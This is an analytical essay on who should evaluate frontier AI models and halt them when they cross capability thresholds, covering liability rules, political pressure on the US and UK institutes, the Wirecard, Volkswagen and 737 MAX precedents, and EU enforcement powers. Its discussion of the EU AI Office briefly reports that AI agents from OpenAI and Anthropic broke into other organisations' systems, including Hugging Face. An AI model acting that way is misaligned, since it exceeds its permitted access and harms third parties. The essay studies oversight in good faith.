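In the invented case, the skipped test is good evidence of carelessness, but the victims must also show that it made a difference. Suppose the nine tests that the nonprofit ran would catch half of all crossings, and all ten would catch 80%. If a model has crossed and the nine tests missed it, the tenth would have caught it with a probability of

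(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 60%.

That is enough for a civil court, which asks whether something is more likely than not. If all ten tests caught only 70%, the figure would be 40% and the claim would probably fail. The victims must also show that a ruling against the model would have stopped the attack. This is easier if the ruling is binding, so giving evaluators the power to halt a model also makes them easier to sue. If the ruling is only advisory, the evaluator could argue that the developer might have released the model anyway.

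### What a developer could recover after a false alarm

The developer's best claim is for breach of contract, because the scoring fault may have broken the evaluator's promise to test competently. But the contract can cap damages, often at the size of the evaluator's fee, and exclude lost profits. The developer would then recover a tiny part of its $600 million loss.

Disparagement is harder to prove. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker maker sued over a magazine review that said the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". The US Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An honest scoring error by an evaluator would not meet that test.

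Many rulings would also count as opinion. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), a Colorado school district hired two of Moody's competitors to rate its bonds. Moody's published its own negative view on the day of the sale, which the district said forced it to offer investors better terms. The district sued for interference and for publishing a damaging falsehood, among other things. A federal appeals court rejected the claims because Moody's had expressed an opinion too general to prove false. By that reasoning, an evaluator could safely write that it was "plausible" that a model had crossed a threshold. It would have less protection for a specific false statement, such as that the model had passed eight tests when it had passed three. An evaluator that published its ruling could also seek early dismissal of weak claims under California's law against suits that punish people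 for speaking on public issues.

The developer would also have trouble proving that the ruling was wrong, because a halted model that has hurt nobody might still have been dangerous if released. An implant, by contrast, can be cut open to see what is inside. Only a fault in the evaluator's method, such as the scoring error, is easy to demonstrate.

Even a weak claim can frighten a small nonprofit evaluator, because a developer that has lost $600 million can afford years of litigation and the evaluator could go bankrupt before winning.

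### Government evaluators and the Varig case

If CAISI had made the same mistakes, both the victims and the developer would have found it harder to get compensation. In *United States v. Varig Airlines*, the Supreme Court considered two aircraft fires. In 1973, a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and the victims' families argued that the government had been negligent in approving the design, because the safety rules required a waste bin that could contain a fire and this one could not. The other fire, in 1968, killed four people on a small air taxi with a petrol-burning cabin heater that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also approved.

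The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", even if an official abuses that discretion. Chief Justice Burger (1984) wrote for a unanimous court that this exception barred both suits. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, so it left most testing to manufacturers and made only spot checks. The court treated that choice, and the inspectors' decisions about what to check, as policy judgements that courts should not second-guess. In *Holbrook v. United States*, a federal appeal court applied the exception to an FAA inspector's certification of a single aircraft.

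Four years after *Varig*, the Supreme Court limited the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine, and the disease left him almost completely paralysed. His family argued that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required. Justice Marshall wrote that the exception did not protect officials who had skipped a mandatory step, because they had no choice to make. If officials completed every step but wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, the government's immunity would depend on whether that conclusion involved a policy judgement.

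The victims in the invented case could therefore sue if a statute or regulation had required CAISI to run all ten tests. If CAISI could choose its tests, *Varig* would probably protect its decision to skip one, especially if the agency was short of staff. Pre-registered criteria would make a government evaluator more accountable if they were mandatory, but that would also give the agency a reason to keep them vague.

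After a false alarm, the developer would have almost no claim for damages, because the Act excludes claims based on misrepresentation, libel, slander and interference with contracts. The developer could ask a court to set the ruling aside as arbitrary, but this would not normally recover its losses. Suing the officials personally would be no easier. LSU Law's *Discretionary Acts* explains that officials are immune for such decisions unless a reasonable person in their position would have known they were acting illegally.

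A private evaluator licensed by the government would not automatically share this immunity. RINA, a ship inspector, had certified a ferry on Panama's behalf, and more than 1,000 people died when the ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006. RINA tried to claim Panama's immunity, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that survivors and victims' relatives could sue it in Italy unless it had exercised public powers. An AI evaluator whose ruling legally forced a company to stop would have a stronger claim to be exercising such powers than a ship inspector applying fixed technical rules.

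### Could the developer hide behind the ruling?

The victims would probably sue the developer first, since it has far more money than the nonprofit evaluator. The developer could reply that it took reasonable care because an independent expert had cleared the model, and it could also try to shift some of the blame to the evaluator. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the developer may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault (DLA Piper, 2025).

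Blaming the evaluator can leave victims with less money. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury puts 30% of the fault on a bankrupt nonprofit evaluator, the victims lose 30% of those damages, although the developer could still have to pay all their medical bills and lost earnings.

The original version of SB 813, the Californian bill to license private verifiers, would have given developers much more protection. Certification that a developer met the verifier's standards would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but uses it anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the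 family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee warned that companies would avoid looking for dangers in a certified product so that nobody could show they had known.

Supporters of the bill, including a group of AI experts, argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency, and that legal clarity would encourage developers to take part. The second argument is somewhat persuasive because developers had little reason to seek voluntary certification without a reward. But the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had met good independent standards. A complete shield from liability would make a difference mainly when the standards were bad or the company had been careless despite meeting them.

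According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the complete defence became a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut with evidence. A later rewrite removed the presumption. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that the governor had signed the bill and another creating a state registry of auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The audits it defines cover a company's internal controls, so it is unclear whether a threshold ruling would count.

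The software industry dislikes even this. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that companies would feel pressure to buy audits just to defend themselves in court. It wanted the law to state that not having an audit could not by itself prove negligence. That request is reasonable while qualified auditors are scarce, but it would be less reasonable for a developer that could have had an evaluation and refused.

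Amodei does not want compliance to shield developers from lawsuits and would keep the ordinary rules of negligence. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that companies should be responsible, in proportion to their fault, for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. He wants regulation in addition to liability. Under this approach, a favourable ruling would still be useful evidence for a developer, much as under the final version of SB 813, but victims could reply that the developer had hidden test results or ignored later warnings. They could also point out that a ruling on what a model can do is weak evidence of how well the developer guarded it against theft.

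OpenAI's blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan calls this a stance and not a standard. It leaves open who may sue, how careful a developer must be, and whether following the rules is a complete defence or only evidence of care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that make a person liable for any harm they cause, even if the person took reasonable precautions. Under strict liability of this kind, an evaluator's clearance would give the developer no defence. This would be the simplest way to stop developers from using a ruling to avoid liability, but it would also give them less reason to ask for one.

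### How the fear of lawsuits changes a ruling

An evaluator that worries about its own losses may use a different cut-off from the public's, just as a developer would. Its cut-off still follows the earlier formula, b/(a + b), but a and b are now the evaluator's own expected losses from a miss and a false alarm, respectively, instead of the public's.

The table applies this to the nonprofit, which cannot pay out more than the $20 million it owns. For simplicity, the table assumes that every wrong ruling leads to a successful claim.

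| Who can sue | a | b | Evaluator's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims only | $20 million | $0 | 0%: it halts any model that might have crossed |
| The developer only | $0 | $20 million | 100%: it never halts a model unless it is certain |
| Both, without a cap | $20 million | $20 million | 50% |
| Both, with separate caps | $18 million | $2 million | 10% |

If both sides can sue without limit, the nonprofit would treat a catastrophe and a mistaken halt as equally serious, because either would bankrupt it, even though the catastrophe might cost thousands of times as much. A single cap for all claims has the same effect. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the cap for misses has to be nine times the cap for false alarms to produce the appropriate 10% cut-off.

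False alarms are also a normal result of a cautious rule. If an evaluator correctly halts models that each have a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold, 85% of those halts will be false alarms. An evaluator that had to pay for each one would soon stop applying the rule. Negligence law is meant to avoid this by penalizing careless work rather than wrong answers, but a jury that has just heard about thousands of deaths may find almost any omitted test careless.

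Complete immunity removes these distortions, but it also removes the financial reason to be careful. Suppose an extra week of testing costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. That week is worth $10 million to the public, but nothing to an immune evaluator and only $20,000 to the nonprofit, which has $20 million to lose. Neither evaluator has a financial reason to run the tests. Liability is therefore a poor way to make a small evaluator careful about catastrophes, and mandatory tests and independent re-checks are likely to do more. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that, for developers, tort law should play an important role but one secondary to regulation.

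The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for AI auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Such liability is sensible for auditors who skip their work. But if developers could claim the full cost of a mistaken halt, evaluators would have a strong reason to clear models they had doubts about.

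### Caps, indemnities, insurance and immunity

Other dangerous industries have had their liability limited in several ways. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches among the activities that have had liability waivers. In both cases, some victims can still be compensated. A federal programme can pay people seriously injured by a COVID vaccine. Launch companies must insure against harm to the public, and the government may cover part of any larger loss. Four similar remedies could protect AI evaluators.

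| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capped liability | The evaluator pays up to a fixed amount for each error | Victims go short unless someone else pays, and equal caps distort rulings |
| Indemnity | The developer or the government pays claims against the evaluator | If the developer pays for misses only, the evaluator has more to fear from a false alarm |
| Insurance | An insurer pays, and charges careless evaluators more | Insurers have little data, and may exclude the largest disasters |
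| Immunity for good-faith rulings | Nobody can sue over an honest judgement that followed the required procedure | A court must still decide what counts as good faith |

The last remedy has a precedent in American hospitals. Doctors who review a colleague's work can end that colleague's career, and some were sued for doing so. A 1986 federal law protects them from damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the colleague fair notice and a hearing, and reasonably believed that their decision would improve care. Reviewers who acted reasonably can keep this protection even if their decision was wrong.

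A similar rule would suit AI evaluators if it applied equally to rulings for and against the developer. An evaluator would lose its immunity if it skipped a mandatory test, ignored a clear warning sign or hid a conflict of interest. It would then be liable for misses and false alarms, with a separate cap on each, and the levy that funds evaluators could pay for insurance to cover both. In the invented case, the nonprofit would be liable for the skipped test. Liability for the scoring fault would be harder to decide and would depend on whether the nonprofit had made the checks its procedure required.

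The developer should remain fully liable to the victims, because it profits from the model and can reduce the risk in ways an evaluator cannot. Insurance or a compensation fund would have to cover a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. After a false alarm, a quick re-test would usually help a developer more than damages. If the nonprofit had to repeat a disputed test within a week, it could find the scoring fault and lift the halt before most of the $600 million was lost.

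## Can a government evaluator halt its own country's leading AI company?

A government evaluator has less to fear from lawsuits than a private one, but it answers to a minister, who usually wants the country's AI companies to grow, supply its armed forces and stay ahead of foreign rivals. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A US institute that halted the leading American developer would set back its own government's goals, even if its ruling was correct.

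The earlier formula for a pause can include this. Let G be what the government loses from any halt, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. F and M are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and p is the chance of a crossing. A pause now has an expected cost of (1 − p)F + G, and carrying on costs pM. The government prefers a pause only if

p > (F + G)/(F + M).

If F is 1, M is 9 and G is 2, the public's cut-off is 10% and the government's is 30%. If there is a 20% chance that the threshold has been crossed, an institute using the public's cut-off would order a halt that its minister did not want. Part of G may be a real loss to the public, and legislators should count that part when they set the cut-off, but the rest matters only to the government.

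A country may lose less by halting its leading AI company than ministers think. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. If so, the United States could slow down and still match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips. But the paper considers slowing research while companies keep selling their products, and the country would lose more from a full halt.

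### Pressure on the American institute

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The department also gave it a new mission in 2025, which included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That mission made it partly an advocate for the companies it tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points to a further conflict with the Commerce Department's main task, economic growth. Some members of Congress have considered moving the institute to another department for that reason.

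The director's position has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both men. The evidence that Fall was ousted is weaker, because an official told reporters that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Executive Gov.

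If the Post is right about Burns, the pressure was against Anthropic, not in its favour. Later directors have a reason to avoid looking friendly to the company, and an order to halt Anthropic would now look suspicious even if the evidence supported it.

The White House has also moved to supervise the institute's staff more directly. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would start answering to the president's science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people think closer ties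 to the White House could bring the institute more prominence and money, but they also give AI policymakers an early look at findings that might embarrass them.

CAISI's annual appropriation is only $10 million. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer says the British budget is almost six times CAISI's, because it counts half of a two-year loan as part of CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million. When reports of job cuts spread in February 2025, one advocate told Fortune (2025) that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense. CAISI has so few specialists that an ordinary round of cuts could leave it unable to run a particular test. If a finding prompted the cuts, nobody would have to mention it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House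 Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write CAISI into law and raise its budget to $20 million.

The companies also have leverage over the institute. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, which its parent agency, NIST (2026), credits with "driving voluntary product improvements". Developers often give CAISI valuable access to versions with weakened safeguards or none, but they could stop. No one has to act on the results, either. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question before the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, yet Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Both this finding and Kessler's statement to Congress about CAISI's role can be true if officials read its work and then decided on other grounds.

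Control over publication is the best-documented form of pressure. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Testing continued in private. Officials had a respectable reason for caution, as they feared that criminals would misuse the newest models. But Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still was not publishing its research.

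CAISI and the British institute did publish at least one assessment in the meantime, reporting in July that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. One exception is weak evidence of bias, but it is the one we would expect from a government that wanted to protect its own companies.

### The secret testing framework

The rules for reviewing American models before release are also secret. On 4 August the White House met companies to go over its newly finished framework, which it planned to show only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). In a letter published by the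 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition called for the framework's release but accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's complaint is that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

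The refusal letter of 30 October covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

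It is reasonable to keep customer lists secret, but harder to believe that every sentence of the framework would be dangerous to publish. The draft order is also secret, so the public cannot read the document the government cites for its legal authority. Without these records, a developer that officials had restricted could not show that they had treated a rival more leniently.

### The British institute

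The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The department that houses the institute is also responsible for attracting AI investment, and the institute relies on developers' cooperation much as CAISI does.

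The British institute's results have been more visible than CAISI's, though. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none from CAISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her dual role means a worrying result can reach the prime minister quickly, but it also puts the evaluator close to the politician with the most to lose from a halt.

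No British order like the American one to stop publishing has become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the leading models the institute tests belong to American companies, and British ministers have less to lose from a bad result.

### Wirecard

Neither institute has yet had to make a ruling that would halt its own country's leading AI company, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, was one of Germany's few large technology firms and joined the country's main share index in September 2018. On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected forgery at its Singapore office. On 18 February BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, which it had never done for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists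 and several investors for suspected market manipulation.

Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

BaFin knew of the allegations, though not about the missing money, and took them seriously enough to ask a private accounting watchdog to examine Wirecard's books. The watchdog put roughly one person on the job and had not finished 16 months later. BaFin supervised only Wirecard's bank, because it classed the parent as a technology company. It based the ban on a claim from Wirecard's side, passed on by Munich prosecutors, that the company was the victim of extortion and a planned attack on its shares.

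Inquiries into BaFin's handling of Wirecard found incompetence and some signs of pressure. In November 2020 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, criticised BaFin's procedures and its poor knowledge of which shares its own staff held. ESMA also saw a heightened risk of influence by the finance ministry, because BaFin reported to it often and in detail, sometimes before acting. This finding does not show that a minister ordered BaFin to protect Wirecard. After a parliamentary inquiry in 2021, three opposition parties blamed a collective failure of supervision and a desire for a German digital champion. Chancellor Angela Merkel had promoted Wirecard on a visit to China in September 2019, months after the first allegations.

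Probably nobody needed to pressure BaFin, because its officials already found it easier to believe that foreign speculators were attacking a successful German company than that the company's success was fake.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only while a test lasted. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved cars that contained it. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen models emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Californian and federal regulators pressed the company until it admitted using the software, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation on 18 September 2015. Four weeks later the KBA ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars.

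There is no good evidence that the KBA knew about the software. It relied on laboratory results from testing firms that the manufacturers hired. But a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that authorities across the EU had known for more than a decade that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Member states were legally required to enforce the ban on such software, but none of them found Volkswagen's. The inquiry attributed the slow introduction of road tests partly to a wish to spare carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis. Germany's own parliamentary inquiry split along party lines. The governing parties cleared the federal government, while the opposition described an organised failure of the state.

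In this case, the pressure affected which test was chosen, years before anyone had an unwelcome result to suppress. An AI institute could go wrong in the same way if a minister decided which dangers it tested for.

### When governments do act

Governments do sometimes punish important companies at home. A 1998 settlement with American authorities over software much like Volkswagen's cost seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, about $1 billion. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, at enormous cost to the country's largest exporter.

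Most of these actions came late. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed. The agency let the plane keep flying until March 2019, grounding it three days after a second crash and after China and the EU had already done so. The fine on Volkswagen came almost three years after the American announcement.

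The diesel engine settlement is better counter-evidence, because officials found a hidden fault and acted without a visible disaster. It also covered most of the industry, so no single company fell behind its rivals. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that an American government will shut down a leading American system early. But the administration was already hostile to Anthropic, so the episode is poor evidence that an evaluator could halt a company the president favoured.

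### Protections for a public evaluator

A legislature could try to protect the evaluator from dismissal, but in the United States the courts have made this much harder. Federal law allowed a president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025 without alleging any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the restriction was unconstitutional because the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power. The Court also overruled what was left of a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Legal experts had long expected this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so Congress should not count on a quick reversal.

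An institute that could order a company to stop training would almost certainly exercise executive power, since the court's examples include making binding rules, investigating businesses and enforcing statutes. An institute that only tested models and published findings would have a better argument that it does not, because the court accepted that some offices may carry no executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between an evaluator that can order a halt and one whose head is hard to fire. It could try to get both by passing a statute that imposes the halt automatically when a body with a protected head finds that the threshold has been crossed, but a court might decide that the body was in effect ordering the halt.

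The Federal Reserve may be an exception. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court rules 6-3 for presidential removal of independent agency commissioners* reports that the court left the Fed's status open and that a separate ruling kept one of its governors in office while her case continues. The exception would rest on the history of the country's first national banks, so an AI institute could not claim it. Britain has more freedom to protect an evaluator from dismissal. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's finances, and Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the same protection.

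| Protection | Pressure it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Replacing the evaluator quietly after an election or an awkward finding | A US president can still fire the head early |
| Limits on dismissal | Threats to fire the evaluator | Probably unavailable in the US for a body that can order a halt |
| Independent funding | Budget cuts | Control over appointments and mandate |
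| Duty to publish findings | Suppressing or softening a result | Officials may classify the result or prevent the test |
| Deadline after which a finding stands | Delay | Nothing happens if the evaluator never makes a finding |
| Second evaluator with a different sponsor | A narrow mandate or a choice of easy tests | Both evaluators may lack access or miss the same fault |

Independent funding achieves little on its own. Levies on the companies it supervised already funded BaFin when it defended Wirecard. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress, but in February 2025 Trump's acting head of the bureau declined to request the next payment.

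A duty to publish has to be specific, because the general right to government records produced nothing in the Protect Democracy case. The statute could require the evaluator to release each ruling and a summary of its reasons within ten days, and let a judge approve any redactions. The finding should take effect after a set period unless a named official publicly overrules it. The review also has to start automatically, or ministers could avoid it as the FDA avoided its committees.

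The two German scandals are the strongest argument for a second evaluator, because the people who exposed them did not depend on the German government. American researchers and regulators caught Volkswagen, and a British newspaper and foreign investors pursued Wirecard. A second AI evaluator should choose its own tests and answer to someone other than the minister in charge of the first, perhaps the legislature or another country's government. It would also need legal protection, because BaFin used its powers against Wirecard's critics, who turned out to be right.

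## Which country's evaluator rules on a multinational developer?

A second evaluator in another country can catch what the first one missed, but if the two disagree, someone has to decide which ruling counts. Suppose an American company trains a model partly in Texas and partly in the United Arab Emirates, sells it in the European Union and lets the British institute test it. The company wants to start training a successor next week. The evaluators all use a 10% cut-off, but CAISI puts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 5%, the EU's AI Office at 12% and the British institute at 25%.

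Under current law, what happens next depends less on who is right than on what each body can order.

### What each body can order

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. The Commission, which includes the Office, can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and fine a developer that refuses access.

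The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators examined. When it appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore count against it.

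*Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission request safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

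None of these provisions mentions a capability threshold. In the hypothetical case, the Commission would have to argue that a 12% chance that the threshold had been crossed was a serious concern, or that the company had broken one of its duties under the Act.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has used only the mildest of them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg has reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026,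 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That would be five months or more after OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face.

Staffing may explain part of the delay. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

CAISI and the British institute test models with developers' permission. Neither can order a developer to do anything, although other parts of the American government have used export law to force a withdrawal.

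| Body | How it gets access | What it can order | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission | Legal demand, backed by fines | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Not expressly, and lawyers disagree |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | Nothing | No |
| British institute | The developer's consent | Nothing | No |
| The Emirates, as host of a data centre | Its own national law | In principle, a shutdown of the data centre | Only the part on its territory |

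### Stopping training and closing a market

A country that closes its market to a dangerous model stops its own customers from buying it, but the developer can still use the model to build a successor. Closing the market therefore leaves most of the danger in place when the threshold concerns automated AI research.

It is unsettled whether EU law covers unreleased models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the AI Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. The Act also exempts research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models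 used only in-house may still fall under the Act, and points out that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

The Commission's reading is more useful for safety, since a duty to assess risk that began only at release would miss incidents like that one. But a duty to assess risk during training is different from a power to halt training. The Commission could perhaps describe a halt as a safeguard under Article 93. A developer would challenge that in court, and could keep training in the meantime unless a judge stopped it.

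The EU could still penalize the company for continuing. Suppose the company has a turnover of $40 billion, $8 billion of it from Europe, and expects a three-month halt in training to cost $2 billion. The largest possible fine is $1.2 billion, so a company that considered only money would pay it and keep training. Losing a year of European sales would be a much stronger reason to stop. But if the company thought it would lose the lead in automated research by halting, it might give up the European market instead.

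### Four ways to divide the authority

Governments could settle the disagreement between CAISI, the AI Office and the British institute in four ways.

| Arrangement | Result in the hypothetical case | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's home state rules | The company continues | The home state can stop training | It has the most to lose from a halt |
| Each market rules for itself | Europe may close its market, and training continues | No country depends on a foreign regulator's judgement | Weak against dangers from internal use |
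| One lead authority rules for all | The result depends on which authority leads | One procedure and one answer | The developer may choose a lenient lead |
| An international body rules | The result depends on the body's own finding | It can apply one standard to every developer | It does not exist, and states would have to enforce its rulings |

The first three are already used in other fields. In aviation, the home state rules, but each country can close its own airspace. The EU has used lead authorities for data protection since 2018.

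### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Under an international treaty, countries normally accept one another's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, provided these meet common minimum standards. Foreign regulators therefore relied heavily on the FAA when they accepted the 737 MAX. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, less than five months after a Lion Air MAX crashed and killed 189.

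| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Decision | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX | Similarities between two crashes of new aircraft soon after take-off |
| 12 | EU | Suspended flights | It could not rule out a common cause |
| 12 | United States | Kept the MAX flying | Its review had found no systemic performance problem |
| 13 | Canada | Closed its airspace to the MAX | New satellite tracking data that suggested similar flight paths |
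| 13 | United States | Grounded the MAX | Refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site |

China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on the kind of reasoning behind a 10% cut-off, while the FAA waited for evidence linking the two crashes. Investigators later connected both to the same flight-control software, so the early groundings were right. The regulators that acted first also had less to lose from a grounding, since the EU is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, and China was developing a competing airliner.

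The case supports separate national rulings less strongly than it first appears to. The foreign regulators grounded the MAX only two days before the FAA, and none of them had grounded it after the Lion Air crash, when doing so would have saved 157 lives. They had the right to disagree but had mostly left the detailed technical work to the Americans. An AI institute that relied on CAISI's tests would be in the same position.

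After the groundings, Boeing kept building about 42 of the aircraft a month, which it could not deliver, and suspended production only in January 2020. The closed markets eventually halted production because airlines had no use for an aircraft they could not fly. An AI developer, however, can immediately use a model itself without selling it.

Regulators also disagreed about when the MAX was safe again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. The EU's regulator, which had done its own review this time, followed in January 2021 with some extra conditions. China's regulator approved the repairs in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the United States for much of that time, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was about safety.

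### Lead authorities in European data protection

Under the EU's data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases against it. For Meta, Google, Apple and many other technology companies, that country is Ireland. Regulators in other EU countries can object to the Irish regulator's draft decision, and a board of all the national regulators settles any dispute they cannot resolve themselves.

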